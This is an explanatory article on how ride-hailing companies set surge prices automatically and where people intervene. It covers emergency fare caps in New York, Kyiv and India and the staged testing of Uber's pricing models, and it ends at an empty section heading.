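# Human oversight and escalation in ride-hailing companies that use automated pricing

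## How ride prices are set automatically and where people intervene

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber, Lyft and Bolt use a phone app to match passengers with nearby drivers. The company sets the fare, using software that calculates it for each request. When requests in an area exceed the available drivers, the software automatically raises fares there, a practice the industry calls surge pricing or dynamic pricing. Surge pricing began at Uber in 2011, according to Uber's *Rider price and driver fare*, and upfront pricing, in which the rider sees a single fare before booking, followed in 2014.

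Software sets ordinary fares without an employee approving each one. People decide which factors the software may use, monitor how it performs and intervene when a price becomes harmful or wrong. Uber's price calculation is fairly well documented in company pages, papers by its staff and measurements by outsiders, but its procedures for intervening are much less well documented.

### What goes into a fare

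Uber calculates the fare for a trip on UberX, its standard service, by adding a base fare for the pickup, charges for time and distance, any surge and any tolls. It can also add booking fees, taxes and local surcharges. In the original form of surge pricing, the software multiplied the normal fare by a surge multiplier. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, explains that the app displayed the multiplier and the rider had to accept the higher price before any driver received the request. Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber, and Nosko was a business-school professor with access to its data.

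As a formula, the calculation is:

fare = m × (b + p × t + q × d) + f

Here m is the surge multiplier, b the base fare, p the price per minute, t the minutes, q the price per mile, d the miles, and f the tolls and fees that surge does not affect.

This example uses March 2016 Boston rates from Gigworker's *Your Complete Guide to Uber's SURGE Pricing* for a five-mile, 20-minute trip. The higher multiplier, 2.8, is the maximum that Chen, Mislove and Wilson recorded in midtown Manhattan (*Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, 2015).

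| Part of the fare | Multiplier 1.0 | Multiplier 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Base fare | $2.00 | $5.60 |
| 20 minutes at $0.20 | $4.00 | $11.20 |
| 5 miles at $1.24 | $6.20 | $17.36 |
| Total before tolls and fees | $12.20 | $34.16 |

Gigworker's example multiplies only the time and distance charges, which would bring the surged fare to $30.56. The difference is small on this trip, but anyone capping a fare at a multiple of the normal price has to decide which charges the multiple covers.

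Most American riders no longer see this calculation. Uber's app shows them one upfront price, based on the trip's estimated length and duration, traffic, weather, driver availability, and current and past demand. This price already includes any surge. The app tells riders when prices are higher than normal, but it might not show a multiplier. In California, however, riders see an estimate for most ride options, and Uber calculates the final price from the trip's actual time and distance.

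The driver's pay was once a simple share of the rider's fare. Chen and colleagues give Uber's cut in 2015 as 20%, so on the surged trip above the driver would have received about $27.33 and Uber $6.83. Uber has since loosened that link, partly by adding a fixed amount to a driver's pay during a surge instead of multiplying it. It made this change because multiplied pay rewarded drivers for turning down short trips during a surge. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2021) sets out the theory. Under a multiplier of 1.6, the five-mile trip would gain $7.32 and a trip of twice the length and duration $13.44. Under an added amount of $7.80, one of the paper's examples, both gain $7.80, though Uber makes some adjustment for very long trips.

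Uber tells drivers in *Find out about improvements to Surge* that they can now earn more from surge while the rider pays the same fare, or earn the same while the rider pays more. As a result, the amount Uber keeps varies from trip to trip. Uber puts its average service fee in the United States at around 20% and says the fee is negative on some trips, because the driver receives more than the rider pays. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, compared riders' and drivers' receipts in Portland, Oregon, and found that Uber and Lyft took between 43% and 49.5% of each fare. Uber's figure leaves out insurance, tolls and certain taxes and fees, which may explain part of the gap. Anyone supervising prices therefore cannot determine what drivers earn just by capping what riders pay.

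### One pricing cycle

Uber's patent application, *SYSTEM AND METHOD FOR DYNAMICALLY ADJUSTING PRICES FOR SERVICES*, describes the basic process. The system repeatedly counts the people requesting a service and the available providers, adjusts the price up or down from a default, and sends the new price to riders' or drivers' phones.

*Real-time Data Infrastructure at Uber* (2021), a later paper by Uber's engineers, describes how the company ran this loop at scale. The system divided the map into hexagons. For each one, a program took in trip records and the status of riders and drivers over a window of time, applied a machine-learning algorithm, and stored the resulting price multiplier where the app could look it up quickly. The engineers prioritized fresh prices over complete data, so the calculation left out late messages.

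Riders who see the higher price can pay it, wait, or travel some other way. Drivers see a map that colours surging neighbourhoods from light orange to dark red, with the largest extra earnings in the darkest areas, according to Uber's *How surge pricing works*. What riders and drivers do then affects the next count.

Hall and colleagues traced one such episode on 21 March 2015, when a sold-out Ariana Grande concert ended at Madison Square Garden in New York. The number of people opening the app nearby rose to as much as four times its earlier level, and the number of active drivers rose to as much as twice its earlier level. Over 75 minutes, the price multiplier ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 and was above 1.0 for 35 minutes. The average wait was 2.6 minutes, and the share of requests that ended in a completed trip held steady. Hall and colleagues estimate that drivers would have earned 13% less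 on those trips at normal prices.

It is less certain that surge pricing brought those drivers to the area. As Hall and colleagues acknowledge, drivers could have known when the concert would end and gone there anyway. Chen and colleagues, who observed many surges across two cities, found a small effect on supply and a large negative effect on demand. When one area surged above its neighbours, the share of cars newly appearing there rose by 3.7% on average. However, they could not follow individual drivers and had to infer a booking from a car's disappearance. Both papers provide evidence that higher prices reduce requests, but the evidence that higher prices quickly draw in extra drivers is weaker.

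Overriding a price to hold fares down in a crisis immediately removes the restraint on demand, so more people compete for the same cars. Uber cites Las Vegas as an example, where the authorities banned surge pricing during the 2020 Covid emergency. According to Uber, reliability fell so far that the governor created an exemption. The company has an obvious interest in that account, but the mechanism it describes is real.

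### What outsiders measured in 2015, and what Uber discloses now

Chen and colleagues studied Uber's automated pricing without the company's help. They wrote a script that imitated the rider app and ran 43 copies of it across midtown Manhattan and then downtown San Francisco, for two weeks each, in April and early May 2015. Every five seconds, each copy reported a location and recorded the nearest cars, the expected wait and the price multiplier.

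"Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber" found that Uber divided Manhattan and San Francisco into areas with independent surge multipliers. People had probably drawn the boundaries by hand, since their shapes were irregular. Prices changed every five minutes and most closely tracked the gap between supply and demand and the expected wait. There was no surge 86% of the time in Manhattan and 43% of the time in San Francisco, where the highest multiplier was 4.1. In both places, most surge multipliers were 1.5 or lower.

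Most surges were also short, lasting under five minutes according to the paper's introduction and under ten according to its conclusion. A software fault probably explains the discrepancy. Before April 2015, about 40% of surges lasted five minutes and about 20% lasted ten. From April, 40% appeared to last less than one minute, because the fault was briefly sending some riders an out-of-date multiplier, which made single surges look like several shorter ones.

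These figures are out of date. By 2021 Uber's engineers were describing hexagonal zones instead of irregular districts. The company now says that prices "update frequently", respond at a "hyperlocal" level, and reflect forecasts of market conditions as well as current supply and demand. Its surge page gives no update interval, zone map or maximum multiplier. An outsider can therefore learn what kinds of information go into a price, but cannot recalculate it or easily tell whether a particular price is a mistake.

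### How automated pricing goes wrong

Pricing software can work as designed and still set an unacceptable price. Uber apologised and refunded riders after fares surged during Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and again during the 2014 hostage siege in Sydney. A crowd leaving a concert and a crowd fleeing danger can both produce many requests and few cars. None of the inputs that Uber lists records why people want to leave, so more testing of the formula would not have helped. The safeguard has to be a person, or a separate alarm, with information from outside the pricing system and the authority to act on it.

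Pricing software can also break, and the errors can be hard to notice. The 2015 fault is a well-documented example. Each episode lasted less than a minute, and about 90% of them reached only one of the 43 test accounts at a time, so a neighbour's phone would have shown the correct price. In Manhattan the stale multiplier was lower than the correct one 74% of the time, which gave riders little reason to complain. Chen and colleagues reported their findings to Uber in August, about four months after the fault appeared in their data, and Uber's engineers then found the cause quickly. A breakdown can also remove surge altogether, as a 26-minute outage did in New York on New Year's Eve 2014–15.

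A company needs testing, continuous monitoring and a fast way to restore a working version to guard against such faults. *Real-time Data Infrastructure at Uber* describes a design in which another region automatically takes over the surge calculation if one region's data centre fails. This backup protects against a power cut but not against a mistake in the formula, since both regions run the same calculation on the same data and would produce the same wrong price.

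Automated prices can be unfair or unlawful even without an emergency or a malfunction, and these failures are the hardest to notice. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. In 2023 Uber had begun to vary the rider's price and the driver's pay independently in the United Kingdom. Its median cut then rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it exceeded 50%, but the mean stayed at 25%, so anyone watching only the mean would have missed the change. The drivers were volunteers, and the study could not isolate the new pricing as the cause of lower hourly pay, but the spread in Uber's cut is a direct result of the new pricing. Riders have a similar grievance about differing prices. On one route in Kansas City, Missouri, Consumer Reports (2026) found 29 different prices among 55 potential customers for the same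 ride at the same time.

An emergency team would never receive an alert about this. Finding it requires comparing records of individual trips across many people, and someone at the company, a regulator or a court must have the authority to demand a change.

### Where people can act

Staff can first intervene before a pricing model's release, when they choose its inputs, draw the zones, set any permanent price cap and decide which tests the model must pass before it sets real fares. These choices can matter as much as any later intervention. In 2015, for example, the zone boundaries around Times Square meant that riders could have found a lower price 10% to 20% of the time by walking to the next zone.

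Staff can monitor the system while it is running and correct problems. Uber says it monitors driver availability and rider demand by time, place and type of ride, corrects "imbalances and pricing estimation errors", and may plan ahead for concerts and sporting events. It does not say which corrections employees make and which the software makes automatically.

In an emergency, the main tool is the manual override, a human decision that replaces or limits the price the software would have set. One form is a cap on fares, which a company can keep in place permanently or apply only during an emergency. With a cap at 1.5 times the normal fare, the software might still calculate a multiplier of 2.8 for the Boston trip, but the rider would pay $18.30 instead of $34.16. In Kyiv, Bolt, Uklon, Uber and OPTI have limited fare increases to 75% during air-raid alerts and transport stoppages, according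 to *У Києві обмежать зростання цін на таксі під час тривог* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. If that limit applies to the whole normal fare, a trip with the Boston trip's normal fare could cost at most $21.35.

Uber says on its surge page that "our team caps surge pricing in an area" in some situations, such as major emergencies that affect public safety. The company does not explain on that page who is on the team, what evidence they need or how quickly riders see the lower price.

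The answers to those questions depend on escalation, which means passing a decision to someone with more authority under rules set beforehand. The employee who first sees reports of an explosion may be able to confirm them but lack the authority to change fares across a city. Without a rule naming who decides, and who decides if that person does not answer, the software keeps charging the surge price while colleagues look for a manager.

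The last opportunity for a person to intervene comes after a rider complains. In *Why are prices higher than normal?*, Uber tells riders who think they paid too much to select the trip in the app and ask for a refund. The request could lead to human review, in which a person who can change an automated decision looks at it again. Uber does not say there whether an employee or another program decides the request.

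## Setting emergency triggers and price caps in advance

Refunds come only after riders have paid. To hold fares down during an emergency, a company has to decide in advance what counts as an emergency (the trigger) and what price applies once one begins (usually a price cap).

Uber improvised when Hurricane Sandy struck New York at the end of October 2012. For most of the day after the storm, it charged riders the normal fare and paid drivers double, which cost it more than $100,000 (Uber's notice to customers, Casabian, 2012, *Hurricane Sandy / Pricing Update*). The next morning, while much of the city's public transport was still out, Uber announced a return to surge pricing with no stated ceiling, saying too few drivers would work without it. It gave up its own fees so that drivers would keep the whole fare. Critics accused Uber of price gouging, and the company agreed to an emergency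 cap less than two years later (Snyder, 2014, *Emergency in New York?*).

### The New York agreement of 2014

New York's price-gouging law, passed in the late 1970s when heating oil was becoming expensive, prohibits "unconscionably excessive prices" for essential goods and services during emergencies or other abnormal market disruptions. That phrase does not specify a number that a company could put into its software. In April 2014, the state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, wrote in the *New York Times* that Uber might have "run afoul" of the law, according to Vaughan's Reuters report, *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*.

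Schneiderman and Uber announced their agreement on 8 July 2014. It took effect immediately, was to run for three years, and covered every Uber service in New York State that used surge pricing, including UberX, Uber Black and Uber SUV. Uber said it would adopt the same policy in its other American markets, but this was a company promise rather than a signed agreement like the one with the New York attorney general. Unless the parties renewed it, the New York agreement expired in July 2017, and the state has since adopted further price-gouging rules.

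The agreement used the law's definition of an abnormal market disruption as its trigger. *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber*, an Associated Press report by Virtanen, quotes most of the definition. It covers a change in the market, "whether actual or imminently threatened", that results from severe weather, a power failure, a strike, civil disorder, war, a national or local emergency, or some other cause. The words "imminently threatened" are useful to a company because they allow a cap to begin while a storm is still approaching.

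The definition is harder to apply at its end, where "other cause" is followed by "which results in the declaration of a state of emergency by the governor". Journalists disagreed about how much of the list that condition covers. Washington Examiner's *Uber settles with New York AG, will comply with price gouging law* (2014) applied it only to the catch-all at the end, so a power failure would be enough by itself to trigger the cap. City AM's *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general* described emergencies "which result in a state of emergency", a wording that could make the declaration a condition for the whole list. Under the first reading, Uber's staff could start the cap as soon as the power failed, but under the second they would have to wait for the governor. Uber later spoke publicly of capping prices during states of emergency, which suggests that it treated an official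 declaration as the normal trigger.

### How the 60-day formula works

During a disruption, Uber could charge no more than the normal range of its prices over the preceding 60 days. The parties excluded the three highest prices "charged on different days" so that a few extreme nights would not define that range. Meyer quotes the attorney general's wording in *Limiting Uber's Surge During Juno Makes Bad Situation Worse*.

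To apply the formula, a company takes the highest surge multiplier from each of the 60 days and ranks those daily peaks from highest to lowest. It strikes out the first three, and the fourth becomes the cap:

cap = M₄, where M₁ ≥ M₂ ≥ M₃ ≥ M₄ ≥ … ≥ M₆₀

Suppose the five highest daily peaks in the price multiplier are 4.5, 3.9, 3.1, 2.8 and 2.7. The company excludes the three highest, which leaves a cap of 2.8. A trip that normally costs $20 could then cost up to $56.

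The words "on different days" can make the cap much lower. If the day with the 4.5 peak also had separate surges of 4.4 and 4.3, a company allowed to exclude any three prices would use all three exclusions on that day, and the cap would be 3.9. Counting each day once keeps the cap at 2.8.

Earlier emergencies can affect the cap. VentureBeat's *Under legal pressure Uber moves to cap its prices during emergencies* and Geier's (2015) *Uber caps price hike during blizzard* both describe the three excluded days as days without emergencies, but neither explains what happens to the emergency days. Suppose the 3.9 in the example came from the first hour of an earlier storm, before anyone had imposed a cap. If the company removes emergency days before counting, the remaining peaks are 4.5, 3.1, 2.8 and 2.7, and the cap is 2.7. If it keeps the storm in the record but may exclude only ordinary days,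 the cap is 3.9. A slow response to one emergency would then raise prices in the next, so a written rule should remove emergency days first.

The cap also depends on the area over which the company measures peak prices. According to Geier, Uber used the highest price it had charged in each city, so prices in a single busy district could set the cap for neighbourhoods that seldom surged. Even in a busy district, the cap could be too high to lower fares. The highest multiplier that Chen and colleagues recorded in midtown Manhattan was 2.8, so a cap at that level would not have lowered any fare they saw there. The formula prevents emergency fares from reaching the highest peaks of a two-month period, but still allows them to match the fourth-highest day.

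The maximum price under a cap set as a multiple of the normal fare also depends on the normal fare itself. The day before the agreement, Uber announced a temporary 20% cut in UberX prices in New York, which meant that a multiplier of 2.8 would produce a fare 2.24 times the old normal price. If a company raised its normal fares by 25%, the same multiplier would allow 3.5 times the old price. The attorney general described the agreement as limiting prices, but Uber announced its caps to the public as multiples. A limit in dollars per mile and per minute would keep the maximum price the same when the normal fare changed.

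### The caps in two snowstorms

The agreement had an early test in a January 2015 blizzard, when Uber capped fares at 2.8 times the normal price in New York and 2.9 times in Boston, and Lyft announced a limit of double the normal price everywhere. In the January 2016 storm, Uber capped UberX in New York City at 3.5 times the normal price and the more expensive Uber Black at 2.8 times, according to Hahn in *Uber reaches deal with NY attorney general to cap surge pricing*.

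| Storm | Service | Cap | Most that a normally $20 trip could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Lyft | 2.0 | $40 |
| January 2015 | Uber, New York | 2.8 | $56 |
| January 2015 | Uber, Boston | 2.9 | $58 |
| January 2016 | UberX, New York City | 3.5 | $70 |
| January 2016 | Uber Black, New York City | 2.8 | $56 |

Holidays can raise the cap under the New York formula. The 60 days before either storm include Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year's Eve. Because the New Year's Eve surge runs past midnight, it can produce high peaks on two dates and may use up two of the three exclusions. If the holidays added peaks of 4.2 and 3.6 to the earlier example, the four highest peaks would be 4.5, 4.2, 3.9 and 3.6, and the cap would rise from 2.8 to 3.6. The $20 trip could then cost $72 in the same storm.

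Hahn mentions that New York riders had paid very high surge prices on the New Year's Eve before the 2016 storm, which may help explain why the UberX cap was so much higher than in 2015. The 2015 window also contained a New Year's Eve, however, so more evidence is needed to show that the holiday explains the whole difference. Uber's brief surge outage that night might have lowered the peak, or ordinary surges might have grown during the year. Only data on the daily peaks would show why the caps differed. To keep the cap steadier, a company could leave public holidays out of the window or use the tenth-highest day instead of the fourth.

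The two storms also differed in how the cap began. In 2015 the governors of New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts declared states of emergency while the blizzard was still approaching, so Uber could announce its caps in advance. In 2016 the cap began at 8 a.m. on the Saturday of the storm, so riders who set out earlier had no cap. It was to last until Mayor Bill de Blasio ended the city's snow emergency, a decision based on snow on the streets rather than fares. When Hahn wrote, that emergency covered only New York City, but Uber agreed to the cap anyway, and the attorney general announced it on Twitter.

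A forecast blizzard is about the easiest case for a trigger tied to an emergency declaration, because officials have days to prepare and a routine for declaring one. A bombing or hostage siege, such as the one in Sydney in December 2014, comes without warning, and the people fleeing may already have paid surge prices before an official declares an emergency.

### Kyiv's cap for air-raid alerts

In Kyiv, air-raid alerts could provide a faster signal. They stop the metro trains that carry people between the two banks of the Dnipro, and taxi fares multiply each time, according to Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe. UNN's *Kyiv taxi drivers set "astronomical" fares during air raid alert in Kyiv* described fares rising three to five times on some routes during one alert, which began at 4:52 p.m. and lasted more than two and a half hours. On the evening of 8 October 2026,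 when emergency power cuts halted the metro, some trips cost as much as 1,300 hryvnias.

On 27 October, after an attack on one of the city's bridges, Ukraine's infrastructure and economy ministries announced the memorandum with Bolt, Uklon, Uber and OPTI that limits fares to 75% above the base tariff. According to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi said that a trip that normally costs 200 hryvnias may cost at most 350, and one that normally costs 300 may cost at most 525. The limit can be calculated from the base tariff, without searching 60 days of records. The 1,300-hryvnia trips of 8 October would comply only if their normal price were at least 743 hryvnias.

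Officials described the trigger in two slightly different ways. Koretskyi listed air-raid alerts, stoppages of public transport and other disruptions to movement around the capital, and gave that day's attack on the bridge as an example. The infrastructure minister, Mykola Kalashnyk, said in a statement carried by the magazine Focus that the limit applies once a red-level alert is declared. The difference could matter on an evening like that of 8 October. If a power cut stops the metro and there is no red-level alert, the cap would apply under Koretskyi's list but might not under Kalashnyk's wording. Engineers would need a single definition of the trigger before they could connect the cap to a feed of official alerts.

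Their accounts of the ending differ too. Koretskyi said the cap lasts at least two hours after the all-clear "or" until transport and bridges return to normal, which leaves unclear whether the earlier or the later moment counts. Kalashnyk's version settles it in the rider's favour. The cap lasts until public transport and the bridges are fully working again, and in any case for at least two hours after the all-clear:

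end of cap = the later of (all-clear + 2 hours) and (transport restored)

For the alert that UNN described, this rule would have kept the cap in place until at least 9:22 p.m., and longer if the metro had still been closed. The two extra hours are sensible because demand can peak when the alert ends, as people who sheltered at work or in a station all try to go home.

The memorandum has an unusual provision for apps in which the rider proposes a price. The app's recommended fare must stay within the 75% limit, but riders may offer up to twice the base tariff. On the 200-hryvnia trip, the app could recommend 350 and the rider could offer 400. This gives drivers a reason to pass over requests at 350 and wait for a rider who needs the trip enough to offer 400. The effective ceiling on such an app is therefore twice the base tariff, the same multiple as Lyft's cap in January 2015.

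The cap may also leave drivers worse off than on an ordinary day. When the power fails, traffic lights go out and trips take longer, as the news channel 24 Kanal pointed out. Koretskyi defined the base tariff as the price without alerts or traffic jams. A 200-hryvnia trip that normally takes 20 minutes brings in 10 hryvnias a minute. If traffic jams stretch it to 40 minutes, the maximum fare of 350 hryvnias brings in 8.75 a minute, before the company takes its share. If the base tariff rose with the trip's actual duration, the driver would earn more, but the rider could no longer count on the fixed maximum in Koretskyi's example.

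The news site Regionews reported on 29 October that fares in Kyiv had jumped again during an alert, and claimed in its headline that the memorandum had not helped. A jump alone does not prove a breach, because signatories may still charge 75% extra and other companies may charge what they like. An inspector would need the fare and the base tariff for the same trip to prove a breach. Koretskyi said the government was counting on the operators to act responsibly and on other companies to join. The signatories also agreed to share summary data, where they can, on the districts with the most demand, which would help the city plan replacement transport.

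### Caps that are always in force

A permanent price cap needs no emergency trigger. In January 2015, Lyft's prices never went above three times the regular rate, even on ordinary nights, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Uber, learning from Sandy, caps surge pricing during blizzard*. Lyft set a lower limit of double the regular rate for the blizzard. If staff had been slow to notice an emergency, the permanent cap would still have limited what riders paid.

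Governments can also set price limits. In July 2025, India's central government issued Motor Vehicle Aggregator Guidelines that allow ride-hailing companies to charge at most twice the base fare at busy times and no less than half of it. A trip with a base fare of 200 rupees may cost anything from 100 to 400. The previous guidelines, from 2020, had set the maximum at 1.5 times the base fare. State governments write the rules that put the guidelines into effect. They also set the base fare, so a company cannot loosen the cap by raising that fare.

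It is hard to set a single price cap that suits both New Year's Eve and a terrorist attack. A cap low enough to protect people in an emergency also holds down fares on every rainy Friday, when there is a better case for surge pricing. Raising the cap enough to avoid this would allow very high fares in a disaster. New York's City Council considered limits on Uber's surge pricing but dropped them a week before the 2016 snowstorm, which left the city with a cap only for emergencies.

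### Choosing between the designs

A permanent cap is the fastest design because nobody has to activate it. A cap tied to an alert or a metro closure is the next fastest, provided that the company has connected it to the official signal and tested the connection. The New York design is quick only when officials see the emergency coming. Uber could impose a cap sooner on its own judgement, but riders would then depend on how quickly its staff recognise the danger. A company could combine these designs by keeping a high permanent cap for the first minutes, when the situation is unclear, and switching to a lower one when an alert sounds or a duty manager confirms an attack. It would not wait for the governor's declaration to lower the cap, but would treat the declaration as a reason to keep the lower cap in place.

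Riders can predict a cap more easily when it is a simple multiple of the usual fare. A rider in Kyiv who knows the usual fare can work out the maximum. Under the New York formula, the rider would need a record of every day's highest price, and the maximum would change from one storm to the next. Still, the formula was a clear improvement for Uber. Meyer, a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed the cap but granted that it at least let the company know whether it was breaking the law.

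Meyer's main objection was that a cap leaves people with urgent journeys unable to find a car. A lower cap increases this risk. The New York formula, which allowed $56 or $70 for a $20 trip, left drivers most of their usual reward for working during a surge, whereas Kyiv's limit of 1.75 leaves much less. A company can help keep drivers working under a cap by paying them more than it collects, as Uber did for a day after Sandy, but it should decide in advance how much it will spend and for how long. Uber's 2014 policy partly did this by promising the Red Cross its 20% commission on surge trips during disasters. The donation did not increase the supply of drivers, but it removed Uber's direct profit from keeping emergency fares high.

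Companies can evade any of these caps to some extent, mostly by influencing what counts as a "normal" price. Under the New York formula, a company's own earlier prices determine its cap, so four evenings of high prices in two months are enough to raise it. Under a simple multiple, the company can raise the base tariff or move charges into fees that the multiple does not cover. Official base fares, as in India, take the base tariff out of the company's control, though they can fall behind drivers' costs.

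Upfront pricing makes price caps harder to check, because a rider who sees a single fare cannot tell what the trip would normally cost. A cap should therefore require the company to calculate and store the normal price of each emergency trip alongside the price it charged, so that an auditor can divide the price charged by the normal price and see whether the company kept to the limit.

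## Testing and releasing pricing models safely

A cap set as a multiple of the normal fare works only if the software calculates that fare correctly. Companies change this software often, and much of it now consists of machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past data. A faulty new version could misprice thousands of trips before anyone complained, so companies test each version in stages and keep the previous one ready to restore.

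Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, an engineering article from October 2025, describes these stages. Uber runs its models on a shared platform called Michelangelo, which then had over 400 active uses, ran more than 20,000 training jobs a month and made over 15 million predictions a second at peak. The article covers Uber's models in general and does not mention pricing. Uber's *From Predictive to Generative* (2024) lists pricing among the tasks that run on Michelangelo, so the platform's default checks probably apply to pricing models too. It is not known which limits, tests and approvals Uber uses for fares.

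### Uber's release process

Many severe incidents at Uber begin with a change in the incoming data, so the checks start with that data. Teams must mark missing values as missing instead of substituting a number. In a pricing model, a zero in place of a missing driver count would look like an extreme shortage and could raise fares. Software also checks that the data has the expected format and range.

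Data can also differ between training and live use. For example, a language setting might appear as "en-US" in the training records and "en" in live requests, and the model would treat them as different values. According to Uber's *Driving innovation at scale*, the company now records the exact values its live models receive and trains new versions on them. For the most important inputs, the mismatch fell from over 10% to zero.

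After training, the platform produces a standard report on the model's accuracy, the quality of its data and the inputs that influence it most. Staff review this report to judge whether the model is ready for release. They also run the model on historical data and compare the results with what happened. This can expose failures that an overall average hides, such as large pricing errors at the airport in a model that is accurate across the city as a whole.

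The next step is shadow testing, in which the new model runs alongside the current one on the same live requests and the platform records the new model's output without showing it to users. In October 2025, Uber used shadow testing in over 75% of its critical online use cases and planned to reach 100% by the end of the year.

A model that passes goes live for a small share of traffic. If errors, response times or processor use exceed a set limit, the platform automatically rolls back to the last version that worked. After the full release, the platform continues to monitor the speed and availability of the service, the spread of the model's predictions, and any drift in its inputs. Uber reports that problems which once lasted days now surface within hours.

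Uber also gives each family of models a readiness score with four indicators:

- the share of live models that staff have evaluated on past data in the last 30 days
- the share of releases that went through shadow testing
- the share of the code that automated tests cover
- the share of live models with active performance monitoring and alerts

All four measure whether a check took place, so a pricing model could have a perfect score and still set bad fares if its tests didn't check for the right problems. Uber tracks accuracy separately, through an older set of scores.

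Michelangelo has grown since then. Virtualization Review (2026) reported 30 million predictions a second in April 2026, and *Geospatial AI at Scale* (Salhab, 2026) gives a figure above 45 million. Salhab, a programme manager at Uber, lists "safe deployment" among the platform's components. Neither source updates the 75% figure, so it is unclear whether Uber met its target for shadow testing.

### What shadow testing can show about a price

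Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021) describes a test in which the platform copies some or all of the requests that reach the current model and sends them to the new one as well. The test usually runs for days or weeks, and then engineers compare the two models' predictions.

For a pricing model, this would show that the new version priced a trip at $30 when the current version charged $20, but not whether the rider would have paid the higher price, because the rider never saw it.

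Surge pricing makes the comparison even harder because each price affects the next count of riders and drivers. Suppose the current model sets a surge multiplier of 1.5 and the new one, running in shadow, calculates 2.0. If riders saw 2.0, some would wait, and the next multiplier might be lower. But they see 1.5 and keep requesting cars, so the shortage continues and the new model calculates 2.0 again. A shadow test can therefore make a model's surges look longer than they would be in real use.

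Shadow tests may also miss the busiest moments. Uber's 2021 design allowed the platform to pause shadow models under heavy load. If a sudden emergency caused such a load and the platform paused the new model, engineers would have no record of what it would have charged.

In 2025 Uber's automatic shadow testing mainly checked whether predictions had drifted. This is of limited use for a model meant to change prices, because someone still has to decide whether the changes are improvements. A more flexible form of the test lets teams write their own checks, so a pricing team could list the trips with the largest price increases and see whether they cluster in one neighbourhood.

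Some teams instead run their own experiments to measure effects on business results, such as the share of users who go on to buy. Uber gives these experiments full credit as shadow tests in its readiness score. But an experiment can measure how a price affects bookings only if people see that price. A high score therefore does not prove that a pricing model was first tested with its prices hidden from riders.

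### How long a small release takes to reveal harm

A small release limits the number of people a bad model can affect, but it also slows the collection of evidence. Uber's *Building Automated Feature Rollouts on Robust Regression Analysis* (2018), for example, describes a system that released new app features to one group of users and compared that group with everyone else on crashes, freezes and steps such as signing in or requesting a trip. If the difference between the groups exceeded a threshold, the system withdrew the feature.

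The system used a sequential test, a statistical method that lets software check results continuously without raising the rate of false alarms. For a metric that averages about 0.8, Uber needed at least 18,000 users across both groups to be 90% confident that a release had not caused a change of more than 3%. If 80 of every 100 users normally request a trip, a 3% fall would reduce that to about 78.

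The time this takes depends on traffic:

days needed = users needed ÷ users observed per day = 18,000 ÷ 4,000 = 4.5

Under the usual statistical rule, a test needs nine times as many users to detect a change one-third the size. The table applies that rule to Uber's 3% example.

| Size of change | Users needed | Time at 4,000 users a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 180 | about 1 hour |
| 10% | 1,620 | about 10 hours |
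| 3% | 18,000 | 4.5 days |
| 1% | 162,000 | 40.5 days |

A large error therefore shows up within hours, while a small overcharge can continue for weeks. Detection takes longer if only a few riders receive the new version. If Uber's figure assumes two equal groups, 9,000 people use the new version before the team can call it safe. With only 5% of users on the new version, the team would need about 4,700 people on it and 90,000 on the old one. At 4,000 users a day, reaching those numbers would take almost 24 days.

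Tests in a large city gather users much faster, but a test that finishes in three hours on a Tuesday morning provides no evidence about Friday night. A pricing team should therefore set a minimum duration as well as a minimum number of users.

Pricing tests are also difficult because the two groups compete for the same cars. Ashivni Shekhawat, a data scientist who worked on pricing at Lyft, described this in 2018 as testing in a marketplace "with strong interference".

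Suppose an area has 50 cars and 60 potential riders. Half the riders see prices from an old model, and half see lower prices from a new one. At the old price, 25 riders in each group would request a car, and all 50 would get one. At the lower price, all 30 riders in the new group request a car, so there are 55 requests for 50 cars. If each request is equally likely to be filled, about 27 riders in the new group get a car and 23 in the old group. The new model appears to produce 20% more trips. But once everyone gets the lower price, 60 people request the same 50 cars, so the number of trips stays at 50 and ten people don't get a car.

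A company can reduce this problem by switching whole cities, or whole blocks of time, from one model to the other. It then has fewer independent comparisons, so the test takes longer.

### The price discrepancy of April 2015

The fault that Chen and colleagues found in Uber's surge prices shows how an error can escape checks on the model itself. They could recognise it because they had first established normal behaviour. In early trials they placed all 43 simulated riders at one spot for an hour, and every one received the same cars, waiting times and multipliers. Trials at other locations gave the same result. In February 2015, 90% of surges lasted a multiple of five minutes, and price changes arrived within a 35-second span of each five-minute interval.

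In April, multipliers on the simulated phones began jumping briefly to another value and back, usually for 20 to 30 seconds. The jumps came at random moments and affected at most five of the 43 accounts at once. Chen and colleagues also collected prices through Uber's API, which lets other companies' software request data, and found that those prices still changed on the regular five-minute schedule. The multiplier during each jump matched the one from the previous interval. These findings suggested that some phones were receiving old prices, not that the surge calculation had changed.

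A rider could gain or lose from this. In San Francisco, the old multiplier was lower than the current one in 64% of cases. Across the two cities, 30% to 50% of the jumps removed the surge entirely. On the Boston trip with a multiplier of 1.5, one rider might have seen $12.20 while a neighbour saw $18.30. The researchers never booked a ride, so they documented the prices offered, not the prices paid.

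Uber's engineers used the researchers' logs to trace the problem to a "consistency bug", which they were still fixing when Chen and colleagues finished the paper.

The checks that Uber described in 2025 might not have caught this fault either. The model calculated valid multipliers and the servers delivered them without an obvious error, but some phones received the wrong multiplier. To catch this, a company would have to compare, for each trip, the price the model calculated, the price the app displayed and the price the rider paid. Uber has all three prices, whereas the researchers had to infer the fault from 43 accounts.

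### How Lyft and Grab test their models

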